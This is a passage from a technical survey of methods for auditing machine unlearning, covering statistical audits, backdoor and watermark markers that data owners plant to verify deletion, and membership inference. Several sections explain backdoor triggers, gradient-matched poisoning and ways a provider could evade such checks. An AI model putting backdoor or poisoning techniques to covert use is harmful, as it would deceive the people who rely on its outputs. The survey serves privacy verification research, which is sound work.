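Naderloui and colleagues argue that tests on random examples understate the risk, because models memorise some examples much more strongly than others. Their method, RULI, looks for "vulnerable" examples, which an ordinary membership test detects easily. The unlearning algorithm being tested then has to unlearn these together with examples that are hard to detect.

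The RULI experiments on CIFAR-10 used 90 shadow models. The first unlearning method tested raises the error on the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retain set. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RULI detected 7% of the forgotten pictures when they were chosen at random, and 22.75% of the vulnerable ones in the mixed set. For Scrub, which pushes a model away from its original predictions on the forget set while preserving them on the retain set, the figures were 3% and 8.5%. In the mixed setting, the two methods had almost the same gap in forget-set accuracy from a retrained model (7.75 and 7.5 points), so an engineer who measured only accuracy would have missed the difference in leakage.

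Most of the improvement came from the choice of examples. In a separate comparison on Scrub, averaged over ten runs, Naderloui and colleagues' version of U-LiRA detected 1.1% of random pictures from one category and 8.6% of vulnerable ones, while RULI detected 1.7% and 11.8%. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* also criticises earlier audits for choosing examples badly. Its stricter version of U-LiRA still detected unlearned texts with very high confidence.

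RULI also tests privacy and efficacy separately, while U-LiRA combines them. The privacy test measures whether someone with only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten picture from one that was never used. The efficacy test measures whether the unlearned model responds to a forgotten picture differently from how a retrained model would respond to a picture it never used. The results can be very different, as they were for ℓ1 Sparse, which removes a model's smallest weights and then fine-tunes it on the retain set. The privacy test detected only 1.4% of its forgotten pictures at a 1% false-positive rate, hardly better than chance. The efficacy test detected 23.3% at the same rate and was right 81% of the time overall.

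One likely reason is that pruning affects much more than the forget set. In another experiment, the ℓ1 Sparse model correctly labelled only 45% of the vulnerable pictures it was supposed to retain, compared with 96% for a retrained model. Unlearning can also affect the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) used another likelihood-ratio attack and found that most approximate methods did not adequately protect both the unlearned and the retained examples.

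### Thousands of guesses from each run

Testing one example per training run is expensive. Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted a method from audits of differential privacy that gets many guesses from each run. In their main experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 categories, 40,500 pictures were always in the training data and 4,500 others were candidates for forgetting. Each run had four steps:

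1. The auditor chose half of the candidates at random and added them to the training data. The other half stayed out.
2. The auditor trained a model and then ran the unlearning algorithm on the 2,250 candidates that had been included.
3. From the unlearned model's confidence in the correct label of each candidate, the auditor guessed that 1,500 had been included and 1,500 had not, and made no guess about the rest.
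4. The auditor counted the correct guesses. This count is the *overlap score*, and random guessing would give 1,500 on average.

The auditor based each guess on the ratio of a score's likelihoods under two normal distributions, estimated for each picture from fifty earlier calibration runs. The auditor also knew the initial weights and the order of the training data, but not the other random choices, such as any noise the algorithm added. If the real scores aren't normally distributed, the guesses will be worse and the bound on ε lower, but the bound will still be valid.

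The auditor can also group the candidates into batches and include or exclude each batch as a whole. With six batches there are M = 20 ways to include three of them. If the algorithm is certified with δ = 0, any guess is at most e^(2ε) times as likely under one choice of batches as under another, because the audit compares unlearned models with each other. By Bayes' rule, the chance of identifying all six batches correctly is then at most

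e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1)

When ε is 0, this is 1 in 20, the same as random guessing. An auditor who succeeded 90% of the time would show that e^(2ε) is at least 171, and therefore that ε is at least about 2.6, before accounting for sampling error.

Most guesses are only partly right. To cover these, Sarmasarkar and colleagues multiply the expression by the number of possible assignments that agree with the guess in exactly u places. The result, π(u), limits the probability of an overlap score of u. Over L independent runs, the probability that the average score is v or higher is at most

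min over λ ≥ 0 of [e^(−λv) · Σ_u e^(λu) · π(u)]^L

The auditor puts the observed average score into the expression, sets the expression equal to 5% and solves for ε. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the true ε is higher than the solution.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and Shakespeare

Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied this audit to four methods that had no valid guarantee for the models tested. On CIFAR-100, they drew the forget set either at random or mostly from categories absent from the retain set. They also trained a small language model on the lines of 300 Shakespeare roles and made it unlearn 33 of those roles. The table gives the lower bounds on ε.

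| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, by category | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Raising the error on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Alternating between the two, then fine-tuning | about 100 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The Hessian-based method estimates the effect of the forget set from the curvature of the loss, subtracts it in a single step and adds noise. Its proof applies to convex losses, but the classifier's loss was not convex, and the method had the worst result of all on the random split. Adding ten times as much noise reduced the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but it also cut the model's accuracy on new pictures from 51% to 19%.

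Accuracy was a poor indicator of such large ε values. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 classifier correctly labelled 59% of the random forget set and 53% of the test set, a small gap even though the audit put ε above 80.

According to the formula, a bound of 80 requires only about 66% of the 3,000 guesses to be correct, so it doesn't mean that the auditor could identify individual pictures with near certainty. For a single photograph, guessing correctly 66% of the time shows only that ε is at least 0.33. The bound is so high because certified unlearning has to protect the whole forget set at once, and even weak evidence about each of thousands of pictures adds up. The bound therefore depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how much information leaks about each picture.

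The bound also depends on the auditor's settings. For the method that raises the error on the forget set, the highest bound was 90 when each picture was its own batch, 65 with batches of ten and 1.3 with batches of 500. This complicates the paper's main comparison between methods with and without guarantees. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested model clipping, a certified method that repeatedly limits the size of the weights and adds noise. The bound was about 0 throughout, even with a guarantee as loose as ε = 100,000. But this audit used six batches of 750 pictures and 100 runs. By their formula, even 100 perfect runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have produced values like those in the table.

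The batches were large because the noise in model clipping hides the effect of any single picture, and with thousands of small batches the auditor would do no better than chance. The low result is consistent with the guarantee, but it doesn't show how much better model clipping is than fine-tuning. A second certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier checkpoint, continues training on the retain set and adds noise. It also got low bounds, but its proof requires every training step to use the full dataset, and the classifier trained this way was only about 4% accurate, so few companies would want to deploy it.

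Sarmasarkar and colleagues used simple problems with convex losses to see how much of the gap between guarantee and measurement came from the audit itself. For a method that only adds noise to the trained model, with a guarantee of ε = 10, their best lower bound on ε was about 2.5. Even on these simple problems, a low measured value is weak evidence of a low ε.

All the bounds in the table assume δ = 0, but certified methods usually allow a small positive δ. The extended formula multiplies δ by the number of possible patterns of guesses, about e^4475 for 4,500 single pictures. Even a δ of one in ten billion makes the result useless, so the high values in the table disprove only guarantees with δ = 0.

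An evaluator may instead test whether the unlearned and retrained models differ at all. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a test of whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. This avoids some of the difficulties with ε, but almost any approximate unlearning method leaves some difference, and a large enough sample will reveal it. A provider would still need to know whether the difference is large enough to matter.

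### Does fine-tuning unlearn?

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on six datasets in *Auditing Machine Unlearning* and found that methods based on fine-tuning can unlearn effectively. By contrast, in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit, fine-tuning on the retain set was among the worst methods on CIFAR-100 when the forget set came from separate categories, and the worst on Shakespeare. Both studies found that Hessian-based methods can fail even when they come with a formal certificate.

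Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies define unlearning differently. Sarmasarkar and colleagues measure how far a whole forget set can shift the distribution of unlearned models, and a modest success rate over thousands of guesses is enough to produce a high ε. Ye and colleagues classify methods as successes or failures with an approach based on "proof of ignorance". They report that fine-tuning can succeed even when the target data remain in the original dataset. This suggests that they test what the finished model reveals about the data, rather than whether retraining could have produced that model.

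Access may also contribute. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' auditor has dozens of calibration runs and knows the initial weights. Ye and colleagues' audit is designed to work without a retrained baseline or a large set of shadow models, so it needs much less compute but may be less sensitive to small traces. The unlearning methods may differ too, since "fine-tuning" can mean anything from a few passes over the retain set to the fifty that Sarmasarkar and colleagues used.

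RULI's results for ℓ1 Sparse make the first explanation plausible. That method ends with fine-tuning, and it did well on one test and badly on the other, even though the tester's skill and resources were the same. Settling the question would require running both audits on the same fine-tuned models. Until then, a provider that fine-tunes its classifier on the 49,800 retained photographs has some evidence that the forgotten ones are hard to detect, but much less that the result is equivalent to retraining.

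### When an attack fails

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that a failed attack does not show that an algorithm unlearns well, even when the attack is good at ordinary membership inference.

An ordinary attack learns to distinguish training examples from examples that a model never trained on. Unlearned examples may resemble neither. Training first lowers the model's error on them, and many unlearning methods then raise it again, so their *features* (the numbers a model computes from each input, which the attack uses) may differ from those of both groups. The attack still assigns one of its two labels. If that label is "never used", the auditor may report that the model has forgotten an example on which it behaves abnormally. MUSE's overshooting models show such abnormal behaviour.

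Sun and colleagues support the argument with an upper bound on the attack's error. Besides the usual terms for training error and limited data, it contains

√(½ · D∞(F_t ‖ F_u))

where F_t is the distribution of features on which the attack trained, F_u is the distribution for unlearned examples, and D∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. More training data for the attack doesn't reduce this term. However, an upper bound shows only how large the error could be. If F_t is four times as dense as F_u at some point, the term is already 0.83, while no error rate can exceed 1. The formula shows why a mismatch might mislead an auditor, but not how often it does.

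Their alternative is to estimate how far the unlearned examples have moved. It models the features of the forget set as a mixture,

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ) · F_m + ρ · F_n

where F_m comes from training examples and F_n from examples that were never used. A ρ of 0 means that the forgotten examples still look like training data, and a ρ of 1 means that they look new. If some feature averages 10 for training pictures, 4 for new ones and 5.5 for the forgotten ones, ρ is 0.75. The full method also compares how the features vary together, and resamples the forget set to give a range for ρ. According to Sun and colleagues, it outperforms the membership attacks they compared it with and needs no shadow models.

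The mixture has a weakness too, because it can make overshooting look like complete forgetting. If unlearning pushed the average in the example down to 1, well below the value for new pictures, the closest mixture would still have a ρ of 1. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2024) also proposes a graded measure, which scores how completely a model has unlearned each example.

Sun and colleagues also criticise RULI, but their objection is weaker in its case. Both RULI and the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues calibrate on examples that the algorithm actually unlearned, so the tester has already seen what such examples look like. Even so, the bound of 0.17 for raising the error on the forget set in the Shakespeare experiment may only mean that the auditor's score for each passage failed to detect what the model still retained.

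### Who can run the audit

These audits need procedure access and many training runs. For each method without a guarantee, Sarmasarkar and colleagues made 50 calibration runs and 10 evaluation runs, each taking 45 minutes to an hour on one graphics card. The total is about two or three days for a small classifier, which the company in the photograph example could easily manage. Naderloui and colleagues warn that per-example tests may be impractical for large language models.

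An outside auditor could do the same work with the company's code and either its data or a comparable public dataset. If the auditor uses different data or a smaller model, the measured ε may not hold for the deployed classifier. The procedure uses only the code's inputs and outputs, so the company can keep its methods secret, but it could also cheat. If it runs the code on its own servers, it could retrain from scratch whenever the auditor requests a run, and use an edit that takes less compute for real customers. The auditor can rule this out only by controlling the machines or checking what they ran.

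Even an honestly conducted audit measures only the algorithm, so a low lower bound would not show that the company had applied the algorithm to the 200 photographs. A high lower bound would still give their owner good reason to distrust the algorithm.

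## Markers that data owners plant before training

The owner of the 200 photographs can query the classifier, but ordinary photographs have only a faint effect on its answers. The owner can make the effect much stronger by adding a private marker to some of the photographs before uploading them. If no other training data contain the marker, a classifier that responds to it has probably learned from the marked photographs.

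Sommer, Song and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) and published a revised version as *Athena* (2022).

### How Athena works

Athena uses a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Backdoors are normally a form of attack, but here the data owner plants one as a test. In the photograph case, the steps are:

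1. The owner picks a secret trigger, such as four particular pixels set to white, and a random target category, such as "truck".
2. The owner adds the trigger to 100 of the 200 photographs, labels those 100 as trucks, and uploads all 200.
3. The company trains its classifier, which learns to label pictures with the four white pixels as trucks and treats other pictures normally.
4. Before asking for deletion, the owner adds the trigger to new pictures and counts how often the classifier answers "truck". This gives an estimate of p, the trigger's success rate while the data are in the model.
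5. The owner repeats this with a different trigger that none of the uploaded pictures contain. This gives an estimate of q, the rate to expect after deletion.
6. The owner requests deletion of all 200 photographs, sends the new classifier n pictures with the original trigger, and counts the hits.

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider deleted the data, and the alternative, H₁, is that it didn't. The owner rejects H₀ and accuses the provider if there are at least t hits. If each answer is an independent trial, the chances of a false accusation (α) and of a missed failure (β) are

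α = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over k from t to n

β = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from 0 to t − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n queries. The owner decides how large an α is acceptable, takes the lowest t that keeps within it, and calculates β. Sommer and colleagues call 1 − β the deletion confidence. The name is slightly misleading, because 1 − β is the chance of catching a provider that kept the data. How likely it is that a provider that passes really deleted the data also depends on how likely it was to cheat in the first place.

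Suppose the owner sends 30 queries, with q = 0.1 and p = 0.8. The owner should expect about 3 hits if the company deleted the data and about 24 if it didn't. If the owner accuses the company at 10 or more hits, α is about one in 2,200 and β is about one in 220 million. Ten is the lowest threshold that keeps α below one in a thousand, since a threshold of nine would give about one in 500. Raising the threshold to 13 would make α and β each about two in a million.

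### Average users and single users

The 2020 study covered five datasets and four model architectures. When 5% of users took part, marked half of their data and made 30 queries each, both error rates were below one in a thousand. The figures below come from the 2022 version, which added a sixth dataset, 20News, and set α at one in a thousand. EMNIST and FEMNIST contain handwritten characters, ImageNet contains pictures, AG News contains news articles, and 20News contains newsgroup posts.

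| Dataset | Trigger success if deleted (q) | Trigger success if kept (p) | β from these averages | Failures missed by one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 11.0% | 95.6% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² | 2.1% |
| FEMNIST | 8.5% | 99.98% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 95.7% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.08% | 93.9% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.04% |
| AG News | 26.5% | 95.6% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1% |
| 20News | 4.5% | 75.4% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0% |

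The tiny values of β are based on average success rates, but individual users' rates vary. A few users found that their trigger worked on a model that had never trained on their data, probably because someone else had chosen a similar trigger and the same target category. For such a user, p and q are too close together to support an accusation. On five of the six datasets, a single user would miss between 2% and 8% of failures, far more than the values of β suggest. Pooling the results of three users reduced the miss rate to 0.04% on AG News and to less than 0.001% on four other datasets.

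Even the single-user figures are much better than those for membership inference on unmarked data. With 30 queries and the same α, membership inference missed 95% of failures on CIFAR-10.

The number of marked examples matters too. On EMNIST, when only one user took part and marked 50 examples, the trigger worked 48% of the time and β was 0.03. With 100 marked examples, it worked 78% of the time and β fell to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The owner of 200 photographs might therefore have enough, but someone with ten almost certainly wouldn't. The owner must also be able to set the labels, because the company's staff would label a marked dog as a dog and the classifier wouldn't learn the rule.

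### A provider that looks for markers

A marked example, such as a photograph of a dog with four white pixels and the label "truck", is easy to notice. Sommer and colleagues tried three defences against such marks on CIFAR-10, assuming the provider had kept the data. The most effective, SPECTRE, searches for training examples with unusual internal features, discards them and retrains on the rest. It reduced p, the trigger's success rate, from 96% to 59%, which still left β, the chance that the test misses retained data, below one in a thousand. SPECTRE usually found between 40% and 60% of the marked examples, and slightly better detection would have defeated the test. In a separate simulation, the trigger still worked 81% of the time after removing half the marked examples, but removing 70% reduced this to 25% and left β at 0.8.

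Less visible triggers make such filtering harder. Yu Guo and colleagues designed invisible ones in *Verifying in the Dark* (2023), but according to *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this weakened the test somewhat. Wang and colleagues' own experiment with another backdoor method suggests that the loss of reliability can be small. They blended a digit into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. An almost invisible digit worked as a trigger 97.7% of the time, compared with 100% for a fully visible one. The classifier's accuracy was also slightly lower (88.6% instead of 89.2%) because it had to learn different labels for nearly identical pictures.

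The provider must also be unable to tell who is sending the queries. Otherwise it could train a separate model for each owner without that owner's data, and use it only to answer that owner's queries. Sommer and colleagues suggest sending queries through an anonymous communication network such as Tor. If the service requires a login, owners can query on one another's behalf.

The company also learns from the deletion request which pictures to look at, and anonymity doesn't prevent this. If a defence had removed the backdoor during training, the owner would have noticed in step 4 that the trigger didn't work. A company can keep the owner from noticing by waiting for the request before it removes the backdoor. In *Really Unlearned?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had the provider restore the correct labels of the marked pictures and briefly continue training on them. The trigger stopped working,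 even though the provider had trained on the pictures again instead of unlearning them.

Their alternative uses *influential sample pairs*, in which the owner asks for the deletion of some pictures but queries the model with a different one. The owner picks a "reaction" picture, which never enters the training data, and a wrong category for it. The owner then makes small changes to some training pictures, without changing their labels, so as to minimise

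1 − ⟨Φ, Ψ⟩ / (‖Φ‖ · ‖Ψ‖)

Here Φ is the gradient that would teach the model the wrong category for the reaction picture, and Ψ is the average gradient from the altered training pictures. When the expression is close to zero, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so training on the altered pictures also teaches the model to mislabel the reaction picture. If the provider later removes the altered pictures, the reaction picture should regain its correct label.

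This worked on five image datasets when the provider retrained from scratch. Restoring labels, or making the model's outputs on the deleted pictures resemble its outputs on new pictures, didn't change the label of the reaction picture. However, Xu and colleagues altered 5% of the training set, which would be 2,500 pictures in the photograph case, and the owner had to know the model's architecture. The check also gives a single yes-or-no answer without error rates, though Xu and colleagues suggest combining it with a hypothesis test like Athena's.

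Their argument that the reaction picture stays secret is weak. They reason that the provider can't work backwards from the altered pictures because different reaction pictures lead to different altered sets, and not every set of pictures comes from a reaction picture. But if each altered set comes from only one reaction picture, the set identifies that picture in principle. A provider that had logged the owner's earlier queries could search them for one whose gradient matched. The experiments covered only the two fine-tuning tricks, so they don't show how hard this search would be.

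### Owners who did not plan ahead

Few people think about deletion when they first upload their photographs, but data owners in federated learning can add a marker much later because they take part in training until they leave. *VeriFi* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) studied a system with 100 participants, ten of whom sent model updates to a central server in each round. On CIFAR-10, the departing participant planted a marker in round 110, the server began unlearning in round 120, and the participant monitored the shared model until round 200. Participants download this model as part of training, so they have far more access to it than someone who only uploaded photographs.

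Gao and colleagues compared five kinds of marker: backdoor triggers, bits written into the model's weights, artificial pictures close to the boundary between two categories, and two kinds of unusual example that the participant already holds. One of the last two worked best. For this marker, the participant picks examples that the shared model gets badly wrong, such as handwritten sevens that look like twos, and trains a local copy of the model to accept the wrong label. After the server unlearns the participant's data, the model's error on these examples should rise again.

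These examples were also more robust than backdoors to *Krum*, a rule that makes the server ignore updates that differ greatly from the others. Before unlearning, the backdoor trigger worked 84.8% of the time under ordinary averaging but only 6.2% of the time under Krum, which left almost nothing to test. With the mislabelled examples, the rise in error after unlearning was about a third smaller under Krum (11.1, down from 15.8) but still easy to detect. Gao and colleagues call this marker non-invasive because it uses the participant's own data, but it teaches the shared model wrong labels and reduced its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the backdoor.

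An owner whose pictures have already been used to train a model can still alter the deletion request. In *EVE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) start with target pictures that the model was not trained on but labels correctly with high confidence. The owner slightly alters the pictures to be forgotten, again by matching gradients, so that unlearning them also makes the model mislabel the targets. The owner submits the altered copies with the deletion request and later checks whether the model's labels for the targets have changed.

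EVE's hypotheses are the reverse of Athena's. Its null hypothesis is that the provider didn't carry out the unlearning, so an inconclusive result counts against the provider instead of in its favour. With K categories, the owner accepts that unlearning took place if the model mislabels significantly more than (K − 1)/K of the targets, which is the error rate of random guessing. For m targets, the condition is

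√(m − 1) · (a − b) > t · √(a · (1 − a))

where a is the share of targets that the model mislabels, b is (K − 1)/K, and t is a critical value from Student's t distribution. With ten categories, 30 targets and 95% confidence, the model must mislabel at least 29 of them. The approximation is poor at this extreme. A model that mislabelled each target with a probability of exactly 90% would reach 29 or 30 about 18% of the time, not 5%. This matters little for a company that does nothing, because its classifier would still label most of the targets correctly.

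In the main comparison, all the targets changed labels on each of the four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, EVE took about 4 seconds and a backdoor method took 613. But training the model without any check accounts for 599 of those 613 seconds, and the provider has to train the model anyway.

The owner and provider must agree on the unlearning algorithm in advance, and the owner needs gradients, either from the model itself or from a copy reconstructed through queries. EVE also works only for approximate unlearning. A company that retrained from scratch on the other 49,800 pictures would never use the altered copies, so the targets would keep their correct labels. The company would fail the test even though it had removed the photographs completely. It would also fail if it matched the altered copies to the stored originals and unlearned those. A company that passes probably ran the agreed update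 on the submitted files, but the owner must still rely on evaluations of the method to know how much influence that update removes.

Xue and colleagues describe another design with a positive signal. A backdoor stays inactive while the forget set is in the training data and starts working after the set is removed. Unlike EVE, this design requires preparation before training.

### When the marker disappears but the data do not

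If the company retrains its classifier without any of the 200 photographs, the effects of the marker and the photographs disappear together. With approximate unlearning, one may disappear before the other. When Wang and colleagues tested an approximate method on an MNIST model trained with backdoor markers, accuracy fell quickly on the marked examples but much more slowly on the genuine examples due for deletion. An owner who saw that the classifier no longer answered "truck" might therefore conclude too early that the company had removed the photographs' influence. The gap isn't surprising, since no other data reinforces the artificial rule, while ordinary pictures of dogs resemble thousands of others. Because of that resemblance, even a retrained model would get most of the genuine examples right, so the slower fall doesn't prove that they still had an influence.

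A marker can also make an honest deletion look like a failed one. If the owner asks to delete only 20 unmarked photographs, the trigger will keep working after they are deleted, because the marked photographs are still in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that the trigger still worked on every CIFAR-10 test picture after retraining without the requested examples. An owner who may want to delete photographs in several batches needs a separate marker for each batch.

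Gao and colleagues found that the shared model's performance on their markers, except backdoors, closely followed its performance on the departing participant's data. But they measured this under retraining, which removes both. Their markers enter the model late, after many rounds of learning from the participant's data. A server that restored its copy of the model from round 109 would remove a marker planted in round 110 but keep everything the model had learned from that participant earlier. Gao and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which another participant saves an old copy of the model and uploads it after the unlearning. The departing participant sees the marker return only if the copy was saved after the marking. Zhang and colleagues showed that a provider can also pass Athena with a dishonest form of retraining.

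The SMS method in Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper is meant to tie the marker to the data. The owner adds a faint pattern, or seed, to genuine pictures without changing their labels. During training, the provider gives the model a second task, reconstructing each picture from its internal features. The owner then trains a small classifier to detect the seed in the reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, the classifier found the seed in 97.7% of cases before deletion and in none after retraining.

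This method requires much more cooperation than Athena. The provider must add the reconstruction task and let owners see its output, and training took about 40% longer than without any check. The method also relies on the model failing to reconstruct seeds it hasn't trained on. A model that learned to reconstruct pictures in general would reproduce the seed even after the provider had deleted the owner's data, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the data had not been deleted.

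### Markers in text

An author can mark all of a text without adding strange labels, because most sentences can be worded in several ways. A text *watermark* is a statistical pattern in these choices that someone with a secret key can detect. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a separate watermark and finetunes a language model on the marked texts. The model learns the patterns, so its answers to prompts based on an owner's texts contain that owner's watermark. The owner needs only query access to measure how much of the watermark remains after unlearning.

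Watermarks help when the forget and retain sets overlap in content. If two news agencies report the same event and one withdraws its articles, the model can still answer questions about the event from the other's. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model still retains the withdrawn articles, but the withdrawn agency's watermark should disappear if the model has forgotten them. Lu and colleagues built a test set of 8,000 research abstracts, including exact and paraphrased duplicates, with 20 subject categories standing in for 20 owners. When the forget and retain sets contained texts with similar meanings, watermark scores could separate forgotten from retained texts in a retrained model, but the truth ratios used in TOFU could not.

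Lu and colleagues also require the average score to be proportional to the share of the forget set still in use. If an owner withdraws 400 abstracts and the model has effectively kept 100, the score should be a quarter of what it would be with all 400. Full removal should give a score of about zero, so the owner doesn't need a retrained model for comparison. However, the requirement is defined for models retrained on part of the forget set. An unlearning method might change a model's style more than its knowledge, and a low score would then overstate how much the model had forgotten.

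Other recent methods detect whether a model was trained on a text, and an owner could repeat them after a deletion request. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) rewrites a dataset with a watermark and looks for it at points in a model's output where several next words are plausible. Marking about half of the data was enough for detection. The signal also survived further training on large amounts of unmarked text, so a provider couldn't easily erase it that way. The test is less useful for short or highly predictable answers because they contain few of these points.

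Data owners can also insert individual marker texts, often called *canaries*. *ContextLeak* (2025) lists three kinds: random hexadecimal strings, groups of rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". It tests them on private data in a model's prompt, but adapts the first two from work on training data. Random strings are easy to tell apart but easy for a provider to filter out. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) is closer to Athena. It puts a trigger into a document and trains the model to respond with a particular sequence of emoji, punctuation or capital letters. But this also requires adding an instruction to the query and the sequence to the training answer, which someone who publishes a web page can't normally do.

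*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) considers authors who control only their own documents. It reports an AUC above 0.86 even when someone paraphrases the whole text, because some of its canaries affect which topics a model brings up as well as its wording. This evidence is useful but much weaker than Athena's, and an author would probably need to combine many documents to reach similar error rates.

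To test deletion with a canary, an author could generate 1,000 random strings of the same form, publish one of them, chosen at random, on a web page, and keep the other 999 secret. If the model had been trained on none of them, the published string would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first in probability. If it still ranked first after the deletion request, the author would have strong evidence that the model retained the string. The author would also have to rule out copies on other websites. A provider could delete the author's page and retrain honestly, and the new model could still learn the string from a copy.

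## Testing unmarked data through queries

Most people who ask for deletion have put no markers in their data, so they have to rely on membership inference, which is much harder for an outsider than for the company's engineers.

### What an outsider needs

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) described how to run the test with query access alone. The model that guesses membership has to learn from responses to both training examples and new ones, so the tester usually has to train shadow models for comparison. Shokri and colleagues found that classifiers trained with commercial services from Google and Amazon could reveal who was in the training data. One of the datasets in the study held hospital discharge records.

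In the photograph case, the owner would need tens of thousands of pictures like the company's, some idea of the classifier's design, and enough computing power to train dozens of copies. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, trained 32 comparison models to audit a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained each one on the forget set and a random half of the remaining pictures, then made it unlearn the forget set. A regulator's technical staff could do this for a small classifier, but few private individuals could.

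Most of these tests also need the model's probabilities. A service that returns only a label leaves out most of the signal, though Tang and colleagues mention an attack that uses labels alone to look for signs that the unlearning changed too little or too much.

### The unknown false-positive rate

Before accusing the company, the owner should know how often the test would accuse an honest one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for a large production model nobody outside can know this. They have in mind authors who want to prove that a model trained on their work, but their formal set-up also fits a deletion request. A developer has collected some data x and tosses a coin. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removes x and trains the model f on the rest. Under the alternative, x stays in.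 If T(f, x) is the test's score and S is the set of scores that count as evidence of membership, the false-positive rate is

α = Pr(T(f, x) ∈ S), where f is a model trained without x

The probability is taken over models, with x fixed. Estimating it directly means training many models without x, which requires the developer's full dataset, the training procedure, and the money to repeat the training.

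The false-positive rate for a photograph is how often the test would flag it across classifiers trained without it. Running the test on pictures that the company never had and counting the false alarms instead gives an average over pictures for one fixed model. Zhang, Das and colleagues construct an extreme example of the difference. Suppose photograph 12 is a borderline case, and half of all classifiers trained without it are very confident about it, while none is confident about any of the unseen pictures. Testing on the unseen pictures then gives a false-positive rate of zero, when the true rate for photograph 12 is 50%.

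The unseen examples may also differ from the deleted ones. With text, unseen examples usually come from material published after the model's training cutoff, which mentions newer events. Some researchers therefore compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This helps only owners whose data date from those weeks, and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, so that none of the texts were in the training data.

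Another proposal is to compare a published text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling drew the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because its training data would still include encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Rowling would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the books.

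Their argument is convincing for data that the owner chose and published in the ordinary way. It doesn't rule out every test on unmarked data, because random selection makes a test sound, and a marker is only one way to get it. Suppose the owner had sorted 40 photographs into 20 similar pairs and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to upload. If the company later removed all trace of the uploaded photographs, each would have an even chance of getting the higher confidence score in its pair. The uploaded photographs would then score higher in 16 or more pairs only about 0.6% of the time. This test needs no comparison models, and private holiday photographs are unlikely to have influenced anything else in the training data. However, owners rarely choose at random which photographs to upload.

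The other sound option for unmarked data is extraction, which means getting a generative model to reproduce a long passage. Zhang, Das and colleagues mention rules of thumb from earlier work, such as requiring the model to produce a hard-to-predict passage of at least 50 tokens from a short prompt. A model would almost never do this by chance. Extraction doesn't work on classifiers, because they can only output categories.

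### How strong the evidence is with a proper comparison

If the missing comparison model is the main difficulty, a test that has one should do much better. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) checked this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* using OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI has released the model together with its training data and the order in which the data was used. Banaei and colleagues repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with some of the text replaced. For the replacement text, they matched documents into 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. The institute's original model, trained on otherwise the same data in the same order, served as the comparison model trained without the chosen documents.

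They then scored each document by how much more probable it was under the new model than under the institute's. For documents that appeared once in the training data, the AUC was 0.767. With a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the documents left out of training, the test caught only 3.8% of those included. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%. Tests that used no comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

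The experiment didn't involve unlearning, but it shows how well an owner could catch a provider that ignored a deletion request, because that provider's model would be unchanged. Suppose one provider in ten ignores deletion requests, and 1,000 owners each test one document, with a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test would flag about four of the 100 providers that ignored the request and nine of the 900 that complied. About 70% of the flagged providers would therefore have complied.

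Training is much easier to detect when many documents are tested together. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. The test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was an earlier public version of the model, which is the most an outsider is likely to have. Repetition also made detection easier, and the test caught most papers that had appeared in the training data between four and eight times at the 1% rate. A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a much better position than a person with one web page, provided it has similar articles that the developer certainly didn't use.

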